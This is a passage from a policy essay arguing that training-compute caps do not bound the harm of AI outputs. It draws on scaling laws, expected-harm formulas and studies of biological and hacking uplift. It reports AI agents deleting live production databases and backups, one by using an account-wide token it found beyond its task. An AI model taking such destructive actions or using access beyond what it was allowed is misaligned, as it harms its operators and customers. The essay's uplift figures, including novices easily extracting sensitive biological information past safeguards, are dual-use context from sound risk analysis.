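When people say that training compute "bounds" capability, they may mean a limit set by a law of nature, a limit that holds for given methods and data, or a statistical regularity. An energy limit is the first kind, because it relies on the conservation of energy.

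Nothing comparable links FLOP to capability. The exponents in the Chinchilla formula come from fitting curves to experiments, and different data or a different kind of network would give different ones. Simple counting sets a strict limit on how much a file can store, but that limit depends on the model's size rather than its training compute, and it is far too high to rule out any particular message.

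With methods and data fixed, training compute limits how much a model can learn. A developer cannot expect a lower loss than the formula gives for the best split of compute between model size and text. Companies rely on this limit when they commit to very expensive training runs. But the limit changes when methods or data change. By the corrected formula, Gopher's developers could have reached the same loss with half the compute by training a smaller model on more text. A regulator who had taken Gopher's result as the best possible with that much compute would have been wrong once Chinchilla appeared. Methods and data have kept improving, so the capability that a given amount of compute produces has risen over time, as "Algorithmic efficiency: the same capability for less training compute" explains.

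Across developers and methods, models trained with more compute usually score higher, and the pattern is strong for the largest models. Safety engineers can work with a pattern that has exceptions if they know how large the exceptions are, and they add a margin to cover them. For intrinsically safe circuits, the margin is a factor of 1.5.

If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 41-fold gap found by Mertens and colleagues suggests that one model in a thousand would use its compute about 90 times as efficiently as the typical model. To keep all but that one model below a chosen score, a regulator would have to set the cap at about one-ninetieth of the compute a typical model needs to reach that score. Errors in the data probably exaggerate this figure, but real efficiencies may have a longer tail than a bell curve, and no margin based on past models accounts for methods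 not yet invented.

Premise 1 requires a strict limit, but the evidence supports only a limit for known methods and a trend with wide scatter. That is enough to predict that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP will usually be much weaker than a contemporary trained with 10^26 FLOP, but not to guarantee a limit on every model below a given compute threshold.

### Likely texts and possible texts

Even a strict limit on capability would not limit which texts a model can produce. A language model writes by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. It first calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

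p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability at every step. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of positive numbers is positive. Every string of tokens therefore has a nonzero probability, even strings that could never occur in the training data, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

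Long before chatbots, designers wanted language models to give every sentence a nonzero probability. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, written when language models were mainly used for speech recognition, explains that a system that gives a sentence zero probability will make an error whenever somebody says it.

An untrained sampler that picks each token with equal probability from 50,000 has a (1/50,000)^100, or about 10^−470, chance of producing a given 100-token text. The example model, with a loss of 1.89, would give a typical 100-token passage a probability of about e^−189, or 10^−82. Training has made the passage about 10^388 times more likely, but the model would still practically never produce it word for word by chance.

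Users rarely need one exact wording, and a huge number of texts might satisfy a request. The chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts, given the request. Training makes a model capable by raising that sum, which can go from almost zero to nearly one. Training does not change the set of possible texts.

Between the two proposed caps, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, the corrected formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.10 per token. That makes a typical 100-token passage about 24,000 times as likely, a 10-token passage less than three times as likely, and a single token about 11% more likely. These are averages over ordinary text, and a passage that needs rare expertise could gain much more. But there is no amount of compute at which a text goes from impossible to possible.

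An engineer might reply that 10^−470 is as good as impossible, and that intrinsic safety also only makes ignition very improbable. For long texts that take skill to write, such as a design for a pathogen, this is a fair answer, provided that the cap is low enough and methods stay the same. (Drawing many samples and keeping the best improves the odds, which is part of "Inference-time compute: capability added after training".)

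The reply fails for short texts. If "yes" is one of the 50,000 tokens, the untrained sampler produces it once every 50,000 draws on average. A model with even a little training often produces it when asked a yes-or-no question.

Developers can make it impossible for a model to produce some texts. Many programs that run models discard the least likely tokens at each step, and rounding can turn a very small probability into zero. Vieira and colleagues describe ways to exclude a whole class of strings. These restrictions come from the model's design or the software around it, and they are available at any level of training compute. Someone who has the weights can usually remove the ones the software imposes.

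A user's prompt can also change how likely a model is to produce a given string. Morris and colleagues point out that people can get language models to produce almost any string, most easily by asking the model to repeat it.

A limit on training compute therefore lowers the chance that a model will write a long, expert text correctly, but it does not limit how much harm a single output can do. When the chemical worker asks whether the tank is empty, any model can answer yes or no, and more training mainly makes the correct answer more likely.

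## What determines the harm of a single output

The second premise of the argument for a compute cap is that a model's capability limits the harm it can do. Testing this premise requires a way to determine the harm of a single output.

### Harm as a difference

The harm of an output is the loss that occurs with it minus the loss that would have occurred without it:

H = L(with the output) − L(without the output)

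L can measure the loss of lives, health, money or anything else people value. Suppose a plant operator asks a chatbot whether it is safe to restart a pump, but has already decided to restart it whatever the answer. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, its answer does no harm, because the accident would have happened anyway. Or suppose the operator would otherwise have asked a colleague who makes more mistakes than the chatbot. Some of the chatbot's answers will cause accidents, but using it still lowers the expected loss.

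How badly an error affects people has little to do with the loss that developers reduce in training, because it also depends on the case in which the error occurs, as Varshney (2016) points out in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. A model that chooses how much to compress a video stream and a model that diagnoses patients could have the same error rate, but only the second model's errors can kill someone. Varshney counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost is above some threshold, and defines risk as the expected cost of harm.

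For a wrong answer, the expected harm is roughly

E[H] = p × q × S

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer before anybody catches it, and S is the stakes, the largest loss that acting on it could cause in that setting. The formula assumes there would have been no loss without the answer. It also treats every uncaught error as causing the largest loss, so it tends to overestimate the harm.

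Training compute mainly affects p, because models with more training usually answer more questions correctly. The value of q depends on the people and equipment around the model, such as a supervisor who has to sign off or an alarm that stops a machine. A model can help a little by declining to answer when it is unsure, which engineers call a reject option. Varshney warns that a model's confidence is a poor guide in unusual cases that its training data didn't cover, which are often where a mistake is most dangerous. Better training can also raise q, since a fluent, well-argued mistake is harder to spot.

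How much harm a single output can do depends on what it is about, such as the contents of a tank or the money in an account. More training doesn't change either.

### The same answer in three settings

Suppose someone asks a model, "Is it safe to restart the pump?" and the model wrongly answers "yes". If the question is part of an engineering quiz, the player loses a $1 prize. If it comes from a homeowner with a flooded basement, the homeowner burns out a $1,000 pump. If it comes from a chemical plant where a maintenance crew has removed the pump's safety valve, restarting the pump causes an explosion that costs $1 billion. A similar accident happened in 1988 on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Workers started a pump after a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people.

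The figures below are invented. They assume that the homeowner notices half of all wrong answers and that the plant's own checks catch 99% of them.

| | Quiz | Home | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that "yes" is wrong (p) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that someone acts on it uncaught (q) | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| Stakes (S) | $1 | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm | $0.02 | $10 | $200,000 |
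| Expected harm if p falls to 1% | $0.01 | $5 | $100,000 |
| Worst case at either error rate | $1 | $1,000 | $1 billion |

Halving the error rate halves the expected harm in every setting. But the stakes differ by nine orders of magnitude, so the better model in the plant still has 10,000 times the expected harm of the worse model in the home. A lower error rate doesn't change the worst case, which an energy limit controls.

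Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% takes about 8 times the training compute, judging by the slope that Mertens and colleagues measured on the MMLU-Pro exam. A second inspector at the plant who caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would cut the expected harm tenfold, and matching that through training would take almost 900 times the compute. Reducing the plant's expected harm to the home's $10 would require a model that is wrong only once in a million answers, and training it would take over 12 orders of magnitude more compute. We shouldn't expect a slope from one exam to hold that far, but the comparison shows how little a better model can do to offset very high stakes.

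An overall error rate also doesn't show which errors the model makes. Suppose restarting the pump is unsafe on one occasion in 100. A program that always prints "yes" is right 99% of the time, but all its mistakes are dangerous. A model that is right 98% of the time but errs only by answering "no" never causes an explosion, though the plant loses some production. So the p in the formula should count only errors that could lead to the loss in question, and a benchmark score doesn't give that number.

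Averages also matter less when people use a model only a few times. Varshney notes that if a diagnostic model will assess only a handful of patients, its largest possible error matters more than its average error. Similarly, plant operators might ask a model only a few times a year about restarting a particular pump.

### How trust changes the stakes

People give better models more important work and check them less. Suppose the plant's managers stop checking the model's answers because it makes fewer errors. The chance of error falls from 2% to 1%, but the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer rises from 1% to 100%. The expected harm therefore rises 50-fold, from $200,000 to $10 million.

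The stakes can also rise with each new model. A company might let an early model suggest commands, the next run them on a test system, and the one after that run them on the system its customers use. Expected harm increases if, at each step, the stakes grow by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. This may be a reasonable choice for the company, because the model also does more useful work, but the worst harm a single output could cause increases with each step.

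Intrinsically safe instruments also go into more dangerous places than ordinary instruments do, but their certificates state which groups of gases they are safe in, so a buyer knows where the energy limit applies. A training compute figure doesn't indicate which jobs the model is safe to do.

### Why information content does not measure harm

When an operator restarts a pump because a model wrongly answered "yes", the motor and the chemicals supply the energy that does the damage. The answer only affects how that energy is used. Other outputs can affect how a bank uses money it already holds, or how an official uses authority they already have.

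The quantity of information in a message doesn't measure its importance. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the number of bits of information in a message depends only on how probable the message was. Ronald Howard illustrated the problem with this in *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). If losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, then the news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard argued that a theory based only on probabilities cannot describe how much an uncertainty matters to the person making a decision.

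Howard instead measured how much a piece of information improves a decision, using a company that bids for a contract as the example. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which can stand for $0 to $1 million. The lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the company bids b, it wins with probability (2 − b)/2 and makes an average profit of b − ½ when it wins, so its expected profit is

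(b − ½)(2 − b)/2

This is highest at a bid of $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000.

In Howard's example, if the company learned its exact cost before bidding, it could adjust its bid and raise its expected profit by about $10,000. Learning the lowest rival bid would be worth about $281,000, 27 times as much, because the company could bid just under it, or stay out if that bid was too low.

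The difference in information is much smaller. To the nearest $10,000, the company's cost has 100 possible values and the rival bid has 200, so communicating the cost takes about 6.6 bits and communicating the bid takes about 7.6. Knowing the rival bid is worth so much more because it lets the company control whether it wins the contract.

False information can do damage for the same reason. If the company believes a false report of its own cost, it will still bid between $1 million and $1.5 million, and its expected profit will fall by at most $31,000. If it believes a false report that the lowest rival bid is $2 million, it will bid just below that and almost never win, so it loses the whole $281,000. The false report about the rival contains only one more bit than the false report about cost, but it does at least nine times as much damage.

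*Control Information Theory* (2007) similarly argues that cybernetics, the study of communication and control, had no definition of information based on what the information does.

### A false tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. At 1:07 p.m. in New York, they posted a 71-character message: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes, and Reuters estimated that S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in value, according to KQED (2013). AP and the White House quickly denied the story, and by 1:45 p.m. the Dow had more than recovered, according to WUSF's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013).

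The $136.5 billion overstates the harm, because it was a brief fall in market prices and anyone who sold at the bottom sold to somebody who gained from the recovery. Even so, a single sentence led many people to trade on false information, and no AI model was involved.

The sentence had this effect because it came from AP's account, which had nearly two million followers, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. From an unknown account, it would probably not have moved the market. The hackers didn't need special writing skill, only access to a source that traders trusted. The message never appeared on AP's news wire, so a trader who checked the wire before selling had a reason to doubt it. In the formula, AP's reputation raised both the stakes and the chance that people would act without checking, and the quick denial kept the loss from lasting.

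### Deleted databases

AI agents can run commands and use other software, so they can cause harm without persuading anyone. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect a car.

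The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, it deleted a storage volume in response, which took nine seconds. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, and the newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported Crane's statement that PocketOS had been using "the best model the industry sells" and had given it explicit safety rules.

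The agent could delete the data because it had found an access token, a kind of digital key, on a developer's machine. Railway (2026) described the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. Somebody with much less skill than Claude Opus 4.6, or a short script with no AI, could have used it to send the same command. The model's capability helped it find the token, but the token's permissions determined how much the agent could delete.

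The harm also depended on how the command reached Railway. When a customer deleted a volume from the website's dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours so the customer could undo the deletion. But when a program sent the same request through Railway's API, the interface that software uses, the deletion took effect at once and the customer could not undo it, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. The same instruction could therefore do much more harm through the API than through the dashboard, even with the same model, data and customer.

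Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, and changed its API so that customers can now also undo those deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The same command from the same Anthropic model would do much less damage today.

A newer model has also made this kind of mistake. In July 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production system for a test system and wiped its database (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, whose title begins "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data. We can't tell from two incidents how often either model makes this mistake, and the newer one may well make it less often. But when it happened, the size of the loss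 depended on the agent's access and the state of the backups.

### A small chatbot and a vulnerable user

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, many of them about his fear of climate change. His widow believed he would still be alive if he had not talked to it. Eliza ran on an app called Chai, which used a version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens. That took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula 6ND, which is about one-seventieth of the limit in MIRI's treaty.

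The harm the chatbot did is hard to estimate because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The man was already very anxious, and the conversations went on for weeks, so no single message can account for his death. But the case shows that a user's life can be at stake in a conversation with a small model. The stakes were that high because of the man's state of mind. A more capable model might have recognized the danger and persuaded him to get help, in which case more training compute would have reduced the harm.

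### The same email with two different links

An accurate, well-written output can also do harm because of how somebody uses it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful web page or file. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The same email is harmless if the link leads to the project's schedule, but part of a crime if it leads to a page that steals passwords.

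A model that writes an email has no access to the page the email links to, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They recommend putting most defenses where the attack arrives, for example in programs that scan incoming email or block known malicious sites. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a person can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

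When someone misuses a model to write a phishing email, the output does what its user wants, so p in the formula becomes the chance that the email persuades its reader. Similarly, q becomes the chance that no filter or colleague stops the attack, and S is the amount the attacker can steal. More training compute now raises p instead of lowering it. But p can't exceed 1, so if a weak model's email fools one reader in 100, a perfectly persuasive email could be at most 100 times as effective. The amount the attacker can steal may range from nothing to a company's entire payroll.

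The harm of the email also depends on what the criminal would have done without the model. Someone who could have written an equally good email saves only a few minutes by using the model. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that risk assessments measure "marginal risk", the added risk compared with existing models and other technology. This is the same subtraction as in the definition of harm.

They apply their argument mainly to misuse and allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models not to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it makes sense to study the model itself when people rely on it for legal or medical advice, since the model's error rate is then part of the problem. The pump example fits that exception, because training does change p. (Harms that require expert help are a harder case, which "Whether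 severe harm requires a capable model" takes up.)

Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the setting where people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to turn off its autonomy before they approach.

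Engineers sometimes try to certify a component without knowing its final use, and the standard for electronics in cars has a procedure for this. McDermid and colleagues describe how difficult this is even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor on each wheel, a motor on each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. The engineers have to analyze every arrangement, which takes more work than analyzing one actual car. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

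### Limiting the answers instead

Instead of training compute, a regulator or operator could perhaps cap something closer to the harm. One candidate comes from research on "oracle" AI, meaning systems that only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong and others have proposed that an oracle should choose its answer from a short list that people have checked in advance. They worried that very capable systems might manipulate whoever reads their answers, and a system that can only pick from a list has far fewer ways to do that.

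Let the list contain the answers a_1 to a_k. Whatever the system picks, and for whatever reason, the harm cannot exceed

max H(a_i), taken over all k answers in the setting where people use them

This is a true upper limit because it holds even if the model is incompetent, a hacker has taken it over, or it is trying to cause harm. In that respect, it is more like an energy limit than a compute cap is. It also doesn't depend on the model's training compute, so it would be the same if somebody chose the answers by rolling dice.

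A short list of possible outputs can still include a very harmful one. In the chemical plant, a system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can cause a $1 billion loss, even though its answer carries just one bit. Choosing one of 1,024 films for the evening takes ten bits, and the worst a system can do with that choice is waste two hours.

The plant could make the pump system safer by replacing "yes" and "no" with a list of eight instructions, such as inspecting a particular valve or calling the supervisor. Each choice would then carry three bits instead of one. If the engineers have confirmed that every inspection is safe whatever state the pump is in, the worst outcome is an unnecessary inspection and a few hours of lost production. The system would be safer despite transmitting more information, because the new list leaves out the answer that could cause an explosion.

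The number of bits in an output affects how much work it takes to check the possible answers. With b bits there are 2^b possible answers, so 10 bits means 1,024 answers to check and 20 bits means about a million. For free text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470, and nobody could check them all. Repeated questions cause a similar problem, since 50 yes-or-no answers can form about 10^15 sequences, and a series of harmless answers might add up to a harmful plan. A small number of bits makes it possible to check every answer, but the answers still need to be checked.

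The check also applies only to the setting the engineers considered. "Inspect valve 3" may be safe at one plant and deadly at another where the pipe behind the valve is under pressure. An operator who moved the system to a new plant would need to check the list again. The restriction also removes most of a language model's usefulness, because the system can no longer suggest anything its designers hadn't thought of.

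Operators can also limit the stakes directly, without restricting what the model writes. A shopping agent that can spend only from a prepaid account holding $500 cannot spend more than that, because it can't spend the same dollar twice or create more money. It could still leak the owner's address or order something dangerous, since the limit covers only spending. Railway's 48-hour delay similarly limits the harm from deletions, as long as somebody notices in time. The people who run the account or database have to set these limits, because a developer doesn't know before training which accounts and databases the model will be able to access.

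## Whether severe harm requires a capable model

In the accidents described so far, the danger was in place before the model did anything. The tank was full, or the agent already had a key to the live database, so one word or one command was enough to cause the loss. A pathogen that could start a pandemic is different, because somebody has to make it first, and few people have the knowledge and skill to do that.

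The strongest form of the second premise is that ordinary harms may need little capability, but the gravest need expert help that only a capable model can give. A limit on capability would then limit the worst outcomes, even if it did not prevent the harms involving tanks and databases.

The argument supports a cap on training compute only if capable models help people with such projects much more than the internet already does, and if that help depends on training compute closely enough that models under the cap can't provide it.

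### Whether safety can be a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument about phishing emails to biological weapons. They write that information about pathogens is easy to find online, and that the hard parts are getting materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the result. A model could help with these steps, but most of the attacker's questions would be ordinary questions about biology. To be sure it never helped an attacker, the model would have to refuse all requests about bioengineering.

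Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to put safety measures in the model itself, and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe objects to blanket statements that rule out either approach.

Severe harm might sometimes require a capable model, and biology is a good example. A refusal works only if the model can distinguish an attacker from a vaccine researcher, and often it can't. Limiting the model's capability works without anyone having to judge the user's intentions, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't help an attacker, though it can't help the researcher either.

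*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues for focusing on the most advanced models. It addresses "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but the next ones might, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new dangerous ability would probably appear in them first. The article concedes that compute is a poor guide to other harms, such as racial bias or sexual images made without consent. It also proposes that governments test large models and restrict only those found to be dangerous, a much milder policy than a cap on compute.

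According to Transformer's 2024 article, models offered a would-be attacker little more than a Google search did. Researchers have since run several experiments to test whether that has changed.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with a model over what the same person could achieve without it. For a project that either succeeds or fails, it is

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

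Researchers often report a ratio instead, which can be misleading without the starting probability. Doubling a 40% chance adds 40 percentage points, while doubling a 1 in 10,000 chance adds only 0.01. Even that small increase can matter when the stakes are very high. If the project could kill a million people, going from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds 100 expected deaths per attempt.

The same person can't do a project for the first time both with and without a model, so researchers compare groups, preferably assigned at random. The group without the model should have internet access, because an attacker would. Researchers also can't let anyone make a weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

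### Exam questions and written plans

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test therefore measures knowledge that could matter for misuse, but not whether someone could carry out an attack.

Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. A random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with 4 statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with 10. Human experts got about 21% of the text-only questions right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 the leading reasoning model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties.

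A model can reach expert level on such tests without being at the frontier. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a model built for programming that scored about as well as the human experts on the virology test and on a similar test about human pathogens, though it did no better than other open models on either.

These scores are for models working alone. Zhang and colleagues tested how much models help people by giving biology questions and computer-based tasks to 57 novices. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

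On four of the eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three. However, the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices weren't getting the best results the models could produce. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants had little trouble getting sensitive information.

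Amazon tested a longer task in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for invented scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only the internet, another had a model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved a model. An improvement counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

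Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. Yet the experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions as expert level, depending on the domain, so expert-level advice evidently didn't always lead to a better plan. Amazon then trained the model further to fix the radiological problem and updated its content filters, and a repeat of the test no longer found material uplift. The measured danger fell a lot, with presumably little extra training.

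### Novices in a laboratory

A plan that gets high marks can still fail when someone with no laboratory experience tries to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of what novices can do in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a working laboratory in Massachusetts. Together, the tasks resemble the work of producing a virus. The participants received safety training but no technical instruction.

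The 153 participants were randomly split into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

On the study's main outcome, finishing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

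A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access to AI could therefore somewhat reduce the chance of success or more than double it, but is unlikely to triple it.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

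Much of the difficulty was physical or visual, such as keeping cultures free of contamination and recognizing healthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave wrong answers on the task that required analyzing DNA sequences, and novices were poorly equipped to notice the errors. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task than people who used them less.

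Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that Anthropic turned on stricter protections when it released the model because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use such weapons. The trial doesn't show that this caution was misplaced. It left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, where a model might also help, and its upper estimate of 2.6 times per task could compound into a large effect over a whole project.

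Models have also improved much since 2025. The biodefense newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports on Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5, a model available only to approved users. Anthropic judged that the model could help make known weapons but probably not new ones, and was less sure of that than for any earlier model. Without safeguards, according to the document, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from controlled studies and new benchmarks that AI can give substantially more help with weapons than the internet alone, but calls for larger studies to confirm this.

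So the argument's first premise, that capable models give substantial help, is well supported for knowledge but only weakly supported for laboratory work, at least with the models of mid-2025. The gap in laboratory help may not last.

### Dangerous models that need little compute

The argument also holds only if the help depends on training compute, and for some of the most worrying tools it barely does. Many AI models in biology and chemistry learn from protein structures, gene sequences or lists of molecules, and aren't language models. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, general-purpose models make up only about 13% of the database, even counting broad biological models along with chatbots.

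ESM3, one of the largest protein models, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, one thirty-sixth as much as the 400-billion-parameter example model. Models that predict one property, such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape, take even less. Epoch AI finds that the top specialized models use about a tenth as much compute as the top protein language models, the group that includes ESM.

The US government once had a separate threshold for this reason. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required reports on most models above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes. A single cap sets the same limit for both kinds of model. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 would allow a biological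 model 10,000 times the compute of the order's biological threshold. MIRI's limit on training would allow ten times, though MIRI would require inspectors to approve the run.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2022 case in which researchers took a drug-discovery model and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had proposed about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, because someone still has to make them and test whether the predictions are right. But the danger came from reversing the model's goal, which didn't require more training compute.

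RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed how much 57 leading biological AI tools could help with misuse. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should review each case, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the 13 are fully open source, based on the percentage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That report also cites a survey of 375 biological tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that the 57-tool assessment found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it is to get.

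A defender of the premise could answer that these tools are hard to use. A novice wouldn't know which one to pick, how to prepare the data or what the results mean, and so would still need expert help. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two ways AI could add to the danger. AI can lower the barrier to entry, so that more people can do what experts already do, or raise the ceiling of harm, so that experts can do something worse than before. The concern with language models is mostly that they lower the barrier, while specialized tools can raise the ceiling.

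The brief is mainly about AI agents that combine the two by choosing and running specialized tools for a user. A compute cap handles this badly, because if the language model and the biological tool are both under the cap, so is a program that connects them. Even Aguirre's method of counting, which adds up all the computation behind an output, would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model alone and 3.7 × 10^25 with ESM3. The total hardly changes, although the pair can do things that neither model can do alone.

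### What the model learned from

Training data can also make a language model more or less dangerous than its general capability suggests. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks. A British government institute found that it was far behind them at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Someone judging the model by those benchmarks would have overestimated its danger.

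That changed within months. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which starts from the same base model and adds much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Post-training mostly means practice on tasks, with rewards for success. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of the new model with the full training data solved 90.5%.

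Moonshot did not release that version. It traced the growing hacking skill to security material in the training text and to security tasks in post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both, kept the general programming tasks and trained again. The model it released solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

This is a rare comparison of the same model with and without a particular kind of data. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its log-odds of success by 0.80. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds on the MMLU-Pro exam by 0.79. If hacking skill followed the same slope, removing the data did about as much as a tenfold cut in training compute. This is only a rough guide, because hacking differs from answering exam questions.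 A rule based on FLOP would have treated the two versions the same.

The result also shows the limits of removing data. The released model is much better at hacking than K3 was, presumably because finding flaws in programs takes the same skills as writing programs. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training can partly restore filtered knowledge, so others may be able to put back some of what Moonshot removed. But Moonshot only wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the released version of K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they couldn't already get.

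### Long projects and single outputs

Almost all the uplift in these studies built up over many exchanges. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions, or roughly 850 prompts each. Computer attacks can take even more. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the agencies estimated that the same attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

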